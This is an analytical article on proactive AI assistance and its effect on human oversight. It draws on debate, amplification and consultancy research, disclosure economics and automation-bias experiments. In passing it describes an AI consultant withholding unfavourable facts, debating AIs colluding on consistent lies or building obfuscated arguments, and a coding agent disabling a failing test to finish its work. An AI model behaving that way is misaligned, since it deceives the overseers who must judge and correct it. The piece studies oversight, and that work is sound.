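# Anticipatory AI assistance and people's ability to ask the questions oversight needs

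## Assistance that comes before the question, and why overseers need to ask

Anticipatory assistance, also known as proactive assistance, is help that an AI system gives before anyone requests it. Examples include grey text that finishes a sentence, a list of questions under a chatbot's answer, and an agent that reads a person's email overnight and has a task half done by morning. Such help saves effort and can tell people things they would never have thought to look for. It also matters for AI safety, because people who supervise AI systems learn much of what they need by asking questions. Help that arrives before they ask may lead them to ask fewer questions, or may over time make them worse at asking.

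In a hypothetical case, the manager of a small firm receives a forty-page agreement from a software supplier. An AI assistant with access to the inbox produces a one-page summary that the manager did not request. It correctly states the price, the three-year term, the supplier's duty to fix faults within a day and the rules on customer data. It leaves out the termination clause, which lets the supplier end the contract on thirty days' notice but requires a customer who leaves early to pay for all three years. The manager finds nothing false in the summary and signs. Asking how each side can end the contract, and what it would cost them, would have exposed the gap. The manager could have asked the assistant or a lawyer, or checked the agreement, but did not, because the summary had already arrived and looked complete.

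The manager here is an overseer, the person who must judge whether an AI's output or conduct is acceptable. The missing clause is an omission, relevant information that the output leaves out. The manager could at least have checked a false sentence in the summary against the contract. The question about ending the contract would have been an independent question, one that a person forms without the AI suggesting it.

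The case shows how the harm could happen, but not how often it does. A manager with no summary might never have thought about termination either, and a better assistant would have put the clause at the top of the page.

### Forms of anticipatory assistance

Researchers use the word "proactive" loosely. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain in their research workshop proposal, *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, that the word covers simple reminders and content recommendations as well as systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. These forms are easier to tell apart when ordered by initiative, meaning how much the system does before the person does anything.

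Autocomplete shows the least, offering only the next few words of a sentence the person has already begun. But when that sentence is a search query or an instruction to a chatbot, accepting the completion can change what the person asks.

Many chatbots and AI search engines go further by suggesting a few follow-up questions beneath an answer, each of which the user can send with one tap. Under the contract summary, they might suggest "What are the payment terms?" and "Is the price fixed?" A manager who taps both has asked two questions without having to think of either.

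An assistant can also add unrequested material to an answer. For example, someone asks when the first invoice is due, and the assistant also warns them that the contract renews automatically each year. The system has widened a subject the person chose. With a daily briefing, the person doesn't have to choose a subject, because the system picks the topics and does the research. An agent that acts unprompted also picks tasks, so the person receives finished work or a request for approval.

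The higher a system is on this scale, the less the person decides what the conversation is about. Results from one level may therefore not apply to another, and we may learn little about agents from an experiment on autocomplete. Standard measurements are also of limited help. Zargham and colleagues point out that researchers often rate proactive systems with usability questionnaires validated only for systems that wait for instructions, and that these questionnaires miss things like timing and the user's sense of consent. They also report that users typically want to keep control, and prefer a system that starts with little initiative and takes more as they get used to it.

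### ChatGPT Pulse, dots and Muse

In September 2025, OpenAI released a preview of ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing, to subscribers on its Pro plan. The company's reason, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (OpenAI, 2025), was that asking a chatbot for things is "limited by what you know to ask for" and leaves the next step to the user. Each night, Pulse went through the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, along with Gmail and Google Calendar if the user had connected them. The next day, it showed cards on topics it had selected. According to Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse*, OpenAI staff showed reporters cards that suggested sights for a coming trip to Arizona and picked out the pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where someone had a dinner planned. Writing as OpenAI's head of applications in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo promised progress on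 things that matter "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask".

Pulse users could still request topics for the next day, and many of the college students who tried it early began to find it useful once they told it what they wanted. A card disappeared at the end of the day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question. OpenAI also warned that some suggestions would be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user had already finished. Users can easily spot that kind of failure, but OpenAI did not warn in the announcement that Pulse might leave out something relevant.

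By the autumn of 2026 the large companies were selling agents, including Meta, which launched Muse in September. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes a personal agent that makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a person mentioned only once. For example, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, or remember friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. It keeps working after the person closes the app, and comes back when something changes or it needs approval.

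OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. According to Ina Fried's Axios report *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal and sets boundaries for what it may do alone, and the dot then works in the background. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In the Japanese edition of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI tells users that they will feel a dot's real worth when it delivers finished work before they think to ask for it. Since late October, some American subscribers have also received unprompted text messages from their dots, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

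These products are no longer only for enthusiasts. Muse topped the app download charts within days. On 2 December OpenAI made dots available on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to users in Britain and the European Economic Area, and switched them on by default for its large business customers. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes examples of dots catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, then starting a refund request once the user approves.

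Both companies have built in checks. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and a separate agent called the Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The user can also read what Meta calls a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Dots can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but this research is read-only, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. When a dot buys something through OpenAI's payment service, the user first reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to the Ukrainian edition of OpenAI's release notes, *Примітки до релізу* (2026).

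These controls all seem sensible, but they govern what the agent does and do less about what it leaves out. A buyer reviewing a hotel booking sees which hotel the dot chose and what it costs, but not the hotels it passed over. In the contract case, an audit trail would accurately record that the assistant summarised the agreement, but that entry would not lead anyone to the termination clause.

### Why unrequested help can be worth having

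People often do not know what to ask. Not knowing how to prompt a chatbot was among the biggest obstacles for new users, according to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you*, a report on the Pulse launch. In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler finds that most people have no idea what to do with the newer agents either, and thinks that someone who can ask for anything may end up asking for nothing. Unprompted messages get such people started. The messages also reminded Siegler of deadlines buried in emails and turned up related emails that would have taken many minutes to find.

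One of the students who tested Pulse had been discussing with ChatGPT how to arrange his time off during a grant period in Taiwan. In the next card, Pulse advised him to time his plans to the release of train tickets. He said he would never have come across this or looked for it otherwise. In December 2026, a TechRadar reviewer wrote in *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* that a dot had already spotted something the reviewer had completely missed.

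This evidence is thin. It consists of a testimonial that OpenAI selected, an investor's impressions and one reviewer's anecdote. None of it shows how often the surprises are useful rather than useless or intrusive, and Axios noted that plenty of people will not want a chatbot that starts the conversation. Still, the central point hardly needs a study, because people can't ask about a termination clause if they don't know that contracts have them.

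The same holds for supervising AI. Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and discloses, unprompted, that it disabled a failing test to do so. Without that disclosure, an overseer would have to suspect the change before asking about it. Such warnings improve oversight, and a rule that assistants should speak only when asked would prevent them.

People who do not know what to ask gain the most from a briefing, but they are also the least able to tell what it left out.

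### What an overseer's question does

Questions help an overseer in several ways. The simplest is by getting missing facts, as when the manager asks how the contract ends and learns about the three years' fees.

A question can also test a claim. According to the summary, the supplier must fix faults within a day. If the manager asks which clause contains that duty, the assistant has to produce a passage the manager can read, and if the duty is made up, no passage will support it. Lawyers and examiners do something similar when they ask the same question twice in different words and compare the answers.

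Other questions change what is being examined. "Why sign for three years at all?" shifts attention from the terms of the deal to whether to make it. "Which clauses did you leave out, and why?" shifts it to how the assistant chose what to include. An overseer of the coding agent might ask whether it altered the tests, rather than whether its code passes them. Suggested questions can work well enough for getting facts and even for testing claims, but they are less useful for changing what is examined, because they come from the system whose choices are in doubt. A model that left the termination clause out of its summary as too minor may well leave it out of its suggested questions for the same reason.

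This matters more as AI systems improve. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than they do. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In another, consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer, usually while the judge questions it; in open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. A judge facing a lone consultant has to think unaided of the clause that the AI passed over, whereas in debate the opposing AI has a motive to bring it up.

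### Three claims that need different evidence

The worry about anticipatory assistance contains three claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence of another.

Reduced asking is the claim that people ask fewer questions while the help is available. To test it, a researcher gives comparable people the same task with and without the help and counts their questions. A lower count with the help supports the claim, while an equal or higher count is evidence against it. A higher count is quite possible, since a good briefing can make people curious. A lower count alone is no cause for alarm, because people don't need to ask for the price if the summary gives it. Counting only the questions that the help did not already answer, such as the one about termination, is more informative.

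People have lost ability if, once the help is gone, they ask fewer or worse questions than they would have asked had they never had it. Testing for this requires a comparison with people who never had the help. Someone who loses an assistant will probably do worse the day after than the day before, but that drop shows only that the assistant was useful. A proper test randomly assigns people to work with or without the help for a period, then takes it away and gives both groups the same new material. If the group that had help asks fewer good questions, that supports the claim that ability was lost. If the groups do equally well, or the helped group does better because it picked up good questions from the AI, the claim fails for that task and that length of exposure. An hour's exposure in a laboratory would not show the effect of a year's.

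The claim that anticipatory help weakens oversight is about how well overseers judge an AI's work, so counting their questions cannot settle it. To test the claim, a researcher can plant faults, including omissions, in an AI's output and record how often overseers approve work they should have rejected. The researcher should also record how often overseers reject sound work, because someone who rejects everything catches every fault. The results would support the claim if overseers made more wrong approvals with anticipatory help than without it, with no offsetting fall in wrong rejections. Equal or better judgement with the help would count against it.

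None of the three guarantees the next. Overseers may ask half as many questions and catch more faults, because the assistant's warnings give them information they used to ask for. They may keep all their skill but not use it while the help is there, which would resemble automation complacency, the habit of checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. Or their skill may fade without visible harm until the assistant leaves out something important. To establish the whole chain, a study would have to follow the same people from their first use of such help, through its removal, to their judgements of an AI's work. No known study has done so.

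## Theory: who asks the questions, and what silence tells a listener

The manager in the contract case had to think of the termination clause unaided, because raising it was nobody else's job. Researchers who design scalable oversight methods have to decide who should raise such issues. If anticipatory help makes people worse at asking questions, the methods that rely on people to ask them are most at risk.

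Economists have studied the related problem of what to conclude when someone who knows more than you stays silent. Their models also help show when a person can sensibly leave a question unasked.

### Amplification relies on a person to divide the task

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification as a way to train an AI system on tasks too big for anyone to do or judge alone, such as setting economic policy. A person starts with a hard question and thinks of an easier one whose answer would help. The AI answers it, the person asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds the person combines the answers into a reply to the original question. The AI trains on that reply so that it learns to reach the same answer in one step. The person can get further with the improved AI's help next time, and the cycle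 repeats.

One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. The person might ask the AI to compare how useful the designs are, compare their total cost, and search for risks or other problems. Each request splits into smaller ones, so the question about cost becomes questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person then decides how much each consideration should count.

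The only standard for a good answer comes from what the person asks and how they combine the replies. If nobody asks which neighbourhoods would lose a bus route, the AI may learn to assess transport designs without considering those losses, unless they come up in the answer to a broader question.

The person's part also shrinks as training goes on. To save the person time, a second model learns to imitate the questions they ask and how they combine the answers, and this imitator then helps produce the AI's training examples. Christiano and colleagues add that a very sophisticated AI might even take over finding useful sub-questions. The person would then be much like a chatbot user who taps the suggested follow-ups.

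The method could also work on documents too long for the person to read, such as a hundred-page design. The person would split up the question and look at small parts of the document as needed. Someone could review the forty-page supplier agreement this way, but only if they knew to ask how the agreement ends before seeing the clause.

Christiano and colleagues say their experiments do not show whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into sub-questions. They trained a model on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program supplied the sub-questions. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program for each kind of puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Good sub-questions are therefore very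 useful, at least for puzzles that divide neatly.

### Consultancy and European law rely on the judge

Consultancy requires less planning. The judge questions a single AI and only has to find the weak point, not divide up the whole task. A good judge may find it with one question. But the consultant has no reason to suggest that question if the answer would hurt its case. An AI arguing that the manager should sign could discuss the price and the three-year term at length without mentioning the termination clause.

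Someone who supervises an AI system at work is usually in this judge's position, because they face one system with no opponent. The EU AI Act will soon cover some of these people through its rules for high-risk systems, which include some AI tools for hiring and credit scoring. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which covers human oversight, requires a high-risk system to be supplied in a way that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". It must also let them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

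Monitoring for anomalies is a poor way to find omissions, because a summary that leaves out a contract's termination clause looks as normal as a summary of a contract that has no such clause. Understanding the system's limitations, such as which kinds of clause it tends to miss, would help more, but the overseer would still have to turn that knowledge into a question.

The AI Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A person may know about over-reliance and still skip a question because they have forty summaries to approve before lunch.

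Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the AI Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product safety laws in Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A small firm's contract assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

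### Debate gives the job to an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method intended to work even when the judge cannot find the flaw in an answer. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing what the other got wrong or left out.

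In their example, someone wants to know where to go on holiday. Two agents debate the answer: Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice says the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person had forgotten about the passport and did not know about the expedited service, so with a single adviser they would have had to think to ask about both. In the debate they learned both facts without asking, because an agent needed each fact to win.

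Irving and colleagues make the same point with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Write H(q, x) for the judge's verdict on question q after seeing argument x. With one expert, the judge learns only that there is some x for which H(q, x) is favourable. With an opponent, who gives a reply y, the requirement becomes stricter:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is favourable.

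A summary that omits the termination clause can easily meet the single-expert requirement, since the clause is not in x. It fails the stricter requirement if any possible y, such as "read clause 31", would change the verdict. With more turns, the agents can answer each other's replies. If they play perfectly, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears only one expert can settle only the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because real agents do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

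Irving and colleagues also compare debate with amplification. Basic amplification, in which a human or an imitation of one asks the questions, works only if it is harder to lie than to question a lie. In debate, an AI refutes the lies, and the method works only if lying is harder than refuting. Debate can therefore succeed even when good sub-questions are too hard for any human to find, for instance because there are too many candidates. They suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the AI questioner as an adversary that tries to reveal inconsistencies in the answers.

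All of this depends on the opponent noticing the omission. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both sides to keep them evenly matched. But two copies of a model will tend to miss the same things, and if neither recognises that the exit terms are unusual, neither will mention them to the judge.

An honest opponent can also lose even when it knows the truth. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. In this problem, the dishonest side builds a long, complicated argument to which the honest side has no short rebuttal. The judge might do better in such cases by also asking questions. Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) could interact with the debaters between turns, but experiments with human judges have given mixed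 results on whether debate helps.

### A game with four pixels

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit, standing in for a person who cannot take in the whole picture. The researchers first trained it on randomly selected nonzero pixels, which are those that contain part of the pen stroke. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six.

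Two agents that could see the whole image then chose the pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The winner was the agent whose digit the judge rated more likely. The honest agent won for 85.2% of images with four pixels revealed and 88.9% with six, even though the scoring favoured the liar. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine won.

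The judge was the same classifier as before, saw no more pixels and asked no questions, so the improvement came entirely from which pixels it saw. For example, when a few misleading pixels made a 7 look like a 1, the honest agent could respond with a pixel that fitted only a 7.

However, the honest agent did worse when the liar made no definite claim. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The honest agent's success rate fell to 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six. A liar who has named a digit has to defend it, and the honest agent can argue against that digit. Unrequested briefings often lack such a claim. A morning card about three emails contains no claim that the other forty are unimportant, so even a capable opponent would have no stated claim to attack.

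The honest agent also struggled when it needed to show that something was absent. Most successful lies involved passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The easiest way to refute an 8 would be to show a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules allowed only nonzero pixels. Similarly, with a contract, an opponent can quote a harsh termination clause in a sentence, but showing that the agreement has no limit on liability may take the whole document.

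This experiment does not show how much of the gain came from competition. The researchers used random pixels as the comparison, rather than pixels chosen by a single agent arguing its own case, and any chooser who can see the image may sometimes do better than chance. They also chose in advance which agent would be honest. Both agents could test thousands of possible moves against the judge before each turn, but real assistants would not have an exact copy of their overseer to practise on.

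Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which only the debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog. Each debater could talk freely but reveal just one pixel. They played it informally and found lying extremely difficult, because if Alice makes a false claim about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If Bob stays silent about a claim, the judge can take it as true. The judge can draw that conclusion only because Bob can see the picture, can easily prove his point and wants Alice to lose.

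### What a listener can conclude from silence

Disclosure models describe what happens when a person with something to gain can reveal or hide information but cannot lie about it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published such models in 1981. In one of the models in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He can report each piece, hide it or be vague about it, but a product demonstration or truth-in-advertising laws keep him from misreporting it. Milgrom shows that if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer will assume that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything.

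A small example shows why. A product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality, can either prove it or stay silent, and wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible. Suppose the buyer at first assumes that a silent seller's product is average, and estimates its quality at 2.5. Sellers of products with quality 3 or 4 then do better by proving it. Once the buyer realises this, silence can only mean 1 or 2, so the estimate falls to 1.5. Now a seller whose product has quality 2 also gains by proving it. That leaves only quality 1, and the buyer correctly takes silence to mean 1. The buyer ends up knowing the quality of every product without asking any questions.

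If the buyer instead never revises the opening assumption and always reads silence as 2.5, only sellers with quality 3 or 4 speak up. The silent products, with quality 1 and 2, average 1.5, so the buyer overestimates them by one point on average, even though every statement the buyer hears is true.

Even a perfectly sceptical buyer can fail to identify sellers who are hiding poor quality if silence also has an innocent explanation. Suppose there are eight equally common sellers. Four know that their quality is 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and the other four do not know their quality and cannot prove that they don't know. The sellers with 3 and 4 prove it. The six who stay silent are the four ignorant sellers, whose products average 2.5, and the two with quality 1 and 2, so their overall average is (4 × 2.5 + 1 + 2) / 6, or about 2.17. The sellers with quality 1 and 2 would lower the buyer's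 estimate by proving their quality, so they stay silent.

AI assistants are more like these sellers than like Milgrom's. The manager cannot tell whether the assistant missed the termination clause, judged it too minor to mention, or withheld it for some other reason. The assistant may also have no stake in whether the manager signs, in which case assuming the worst would be a mistake. A one-page summary must leave out most of a forty-page agreement, and a manager who assumed every unmentioned clause was harmful would get no benefit from the summary.

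*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders with private information could disclose it to receivers or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average these expectations were right. The receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that, without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about silence.

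The feedback condition matters for daily use of an assistant because a person who reads a briefing rarely finds out what it left out, and so has less chance to adjust than someone who learns after every round what the sender withheld. But the receivers were playing a game built around withheld information, which is quite unlike reading a summary from software that has mostly been helpful. They may have had more reason to be suspicious than the manager does, or less experience of what silence usually means.

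### How an opponent can make up for a trusting listener

If listeners are too trusting, one remedy is to add a second informed party. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, and finds that this depends on the listener and on the parties' interests. A sophisticated listener who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for what the listener lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

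In the quality example, the trusting buyer always reads silence as 2.5. Suppose there is also a rival who knows the quality, can prove it, and wants the buyer's estimate to be low. The seller then proves the quality when it is 3 or 4, and the rival proves it when it is 1 or 2, so the buyer always learns the truth despite holding a naive belief about silence. If the rival is replaced by a second salesman on commission, both salesmen want a high estimate. Neither will mention a quality of 1 or 2, and the buyer is no better off than with one salesman.

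Developers might check an assistant by having a second AI review its summaries. The reviewer counts as a second party, but if both AIs learned from ratings by users who like short, reassuring summaries, they may have the same incentive to leave things out. The debate researchers faced a similar problem when they considered rewarding both agents if both acted honestly. Nobody could define honesty in advance, so the agents might collude on lies that sounded consistent. The researchers therefore kept the contest in which only one side can win.

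### When not asking is rational

Milgrom says such models can also help explain when a buyer should rely on the salesman and when the buyer should pay to gather their own information. An overseer faces the same choice, since asking takes time.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 supplier agreements contain a costly problem. When there is a problem, the assistant volunteers it half the time, and it never raises a false alarm. It therefore warns the manager about 10 of the agreements and stays silent about 90. Of those 90, 10 have a problem, so the risk after silence is 10 in 90, or 11.1%. In general, if p is the probability of a problem before the assistant has responded, and v is the probability that the assistant volunteers a problem when there is one, then by Bayes' rule

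P(problem given silence) = p(1 − v) / (p(1 − v) + 1 − p).

The numerator is the chance that there is a problem and the assistant does not mention it. The denominator is the chance that the assistant says nothing, whether or not there is a problem.

Now suppose that a missed problem costs the manager 100, that asking costs 5, and that asking always uncovers the problem in time to avoid the loss. The manager should ask whenever the risk after silence times 100 is more than 5. With p fixed at 0.2, the decision depends on how forthcoming the assistant is:

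| Chance the assistant volunteers a problem (v) | Risk after silence | Expected loss without asking | Worth asking at a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 16.7 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 11.1 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 4.8% | 4.8 | No, narrowly |
| 0.95 | 1.2% | 1.2 | No |

The switch comes at a v of about 0.79. A manager who stops asking once the assistant is better than that has not lost any ability and is not being complacent, because the assistant's reliability justifies the change. Researchers who study how people monitor automated systems have made a similar argument about how often it is worth checking a reliable machine.

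The manager can misjudge the risk when v differs between kinds of problem. The assistant might volunteer 95% of problems with prices, data rules and deadlines, but only 20% of problems with exit terms, perhaps because the people who rated its summaries seldom read that far. The manager has seen many good warnings and assumes the 95% rate applies to every kind of problem. If bad exit terms are also present in 20 agreements out of 100, the risk when the assistant doesn't mention any is 16.7%, but the manager believes it is 1.2%. The manager therefore doesn't ask about exit terms, even though asking would be worth more than three times its cost.

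Experience may not correct the mistake. Out of 100 agreements, the assistant flags 4 with bad exit terms and fails to flag 16 others. If the manager never asks about exit terms, those 16 stay hidden until someone tries to leave a contract, which may be years later. Until then, the assistant has caught every exit-term problem the manager knows of. That record would make almost anyone more confident in the assistant, and it would look the same whether v were 0.2 or 1.

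The manager can break this pattern by asking some questions that don't seem worth their cost. If they asked about exit terms in 20 agreements on which the assistant had been silent, they would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one problem, and would find about three on average. If the assistant really caught 95% of such problems, the chance of finding any would be only 22%. The 20 questions would cost 100, as much as one missed problem, and would give the manager a much better idea of how far to trust the assistant's silence.

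### The models assume that the listener can think of the question

Spot checks help only if the manager thinks of exit terms as something to check. All of the models above assume this kind of awareness. Milgrom's buyer knows that the salesman has data about the product's quality, and needs only to notice that some of it is missing. The manager in the calculation has a value of p for exit terms and compares it with the cost of asking. Someone who has never considered how a contract might end has no value of p, not even a low one, so they can't use the formula to decide whether to ask.

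A broad question partly avoids this problem because the person can ask it without knowing what the risks are. Christiano and colleagues include one in their transport example, a request to search for any risks. The manager might well have learned of the termination clause by asking, "Is there anything in this agreement that a cautious buyer would want to know?" But an assistant that left out the clause as unimportant may judge it the same way again, and the manager would be more reassured for having asked. A specific question about termination would make the clause much harder for the assistant to omit.

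The models also treat the cost of asking as fixed, but it rises when a person has to work harder to think of a question. When v is 0.5, the manager in the example should ask as long as the cost is below 11.1. Suppose that after a year of ready-made summaries, the manager no longer remembers what supplier agreements usually contain and has to look it up before asking anything useful, which raises the cost from 5 to 12. The manager now stops asking, which is the right choice on these numbers. Each decision along the way may have been sensible, but the manager is left with an 11.1% risk that would have been worth asking about a year earlier.

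## Experiments on people who monitor automated systems

Aircraft and power plants have long had machines that report problems without being asked. Like the summary in the contract case, they direct a person's attention to some things, and the person can still check the rest. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured how well people do that checking and what they miss.

### Constant and changing reliability

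In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with a changing one.

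Tiredness alone cannot explain the gap, because both groups had been watching for the same length of time. Lifeguards do get significantly worse at detecting trouble after 10 to 30 minutes, however experienced they are, according to the University of Chichester's *Human attention has natural limits*. But in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had nothing to do except monitor caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. Monitoring was worse only when people also had other work to do and the automation's reliability stayed constant.

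Many users of AI assistants are in that position. A briefing of much the same quality arrives each morning, and they read it between other tasks. An assistant that was noticeably worse every other week might keep them more alert, but few people would want one.

### Events that the aid did not flag

A missed-event error happens when someone fails to notice a problem because an automated aid did not point it out. Automation researchers call this an omission error and treat it as one of two forms of automation bias. The other is a commission error, in which someone follows an aid's wrong advice despite better evidence.

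*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an aid with people who had none, to find out whether the aid itself causes missed events. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and had to press a button whenever they passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

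The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The group without an aid faced the same events with no announcements.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events among the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

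People with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while people without it missed 3%. Skitka's text implies 35% for the aided group, which does not match the average of 2.44 missed events out of six. People with the aid also followed its wrong instructions on an average of 3.92 of six occasions.

At first, a participant with the aid probably both scans the gauges and reads the announcements. The two nearly always agree, so scanning seldom turns up anything new, and every glance at the gauges takes attention away from steering. The participant then likely begins to look at the gauges only after an announcement, and to treat the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong. Three needles can go into the red for ten seconds without an announcement and return to normal, and the participant never wonders whether there was a problem.

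This can happen even to people who underestimate the aid. On average, participants guessed that it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Anyone who acted on that guess would have watched the gauges closely. Participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more events, with a correlation of 0.44. An overseer who says they distrust an AI system may therefore still not check it.

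Skitka's aid is the closest older parallel to anticipatory assistance. Like a daily briefing, it selected what to bring up without being asked. It was accurate enough to be useful, and people could have found what it left out by looking elsewhere on the same screen. The manager who has just read correct statements about price, contract length and data rules is in much the same position as a participant who has just dealt with a run of correct announcements.

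Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the six unannounced events, but the aided group did better across all 100. It gained about 11 correct responses on events the aid handled properly, and lost about two on unannounced events and about four by following wrong instructions. The aid therefore helped overall if every event matters equally, but it did more harm than good if an unannounced event matters more than about three times as much as any other. Three years' fees could easily matter that much more than the other terms in the summary.

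### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka's team then tried several remedies with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. In each pair, a co-pilot helped monitor the screen while solving multiplication problems. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and told another that they had to. A third group learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them, including by watching the gauges when the aid had announced nothing. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions.

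On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the remedies significantly changed that number. Teaching people about the errors did help them resist wrong instructions. They followed 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the usual training. The "Verify" prompt could appear only with an announcement, so it was absent during the unannounced events, but that does not explain why the training failed to reduce missed events. With only 96 crews across twelve combinations of remedies, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

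These results bear on the EU AI Act's requirement that providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In this experiment, awareness made people better at rejecting bad advice, but it did not help them notice what the aid had left out. Adding a second reviewer may not help either if both people wait for the same system to point out an omission. According to Skitka, automation bias also persisted in a related simulator study of two-person pilot crews.

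In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute complacency to manual tasks competing with the automated one for a person's attention. Both novices and experts show it, and simple practice does not overcome it. If this account is right, giving overseers fewer approvals at once may do more good than telling them to be careful.

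### Taking over from a machine that decides

Automation can also leave people poorly prepared to take over when it fails. Researchers attribute this partly to a loss of situation awareness, a person's ability to notice what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people made decisions more slowly, which was associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the program was working.

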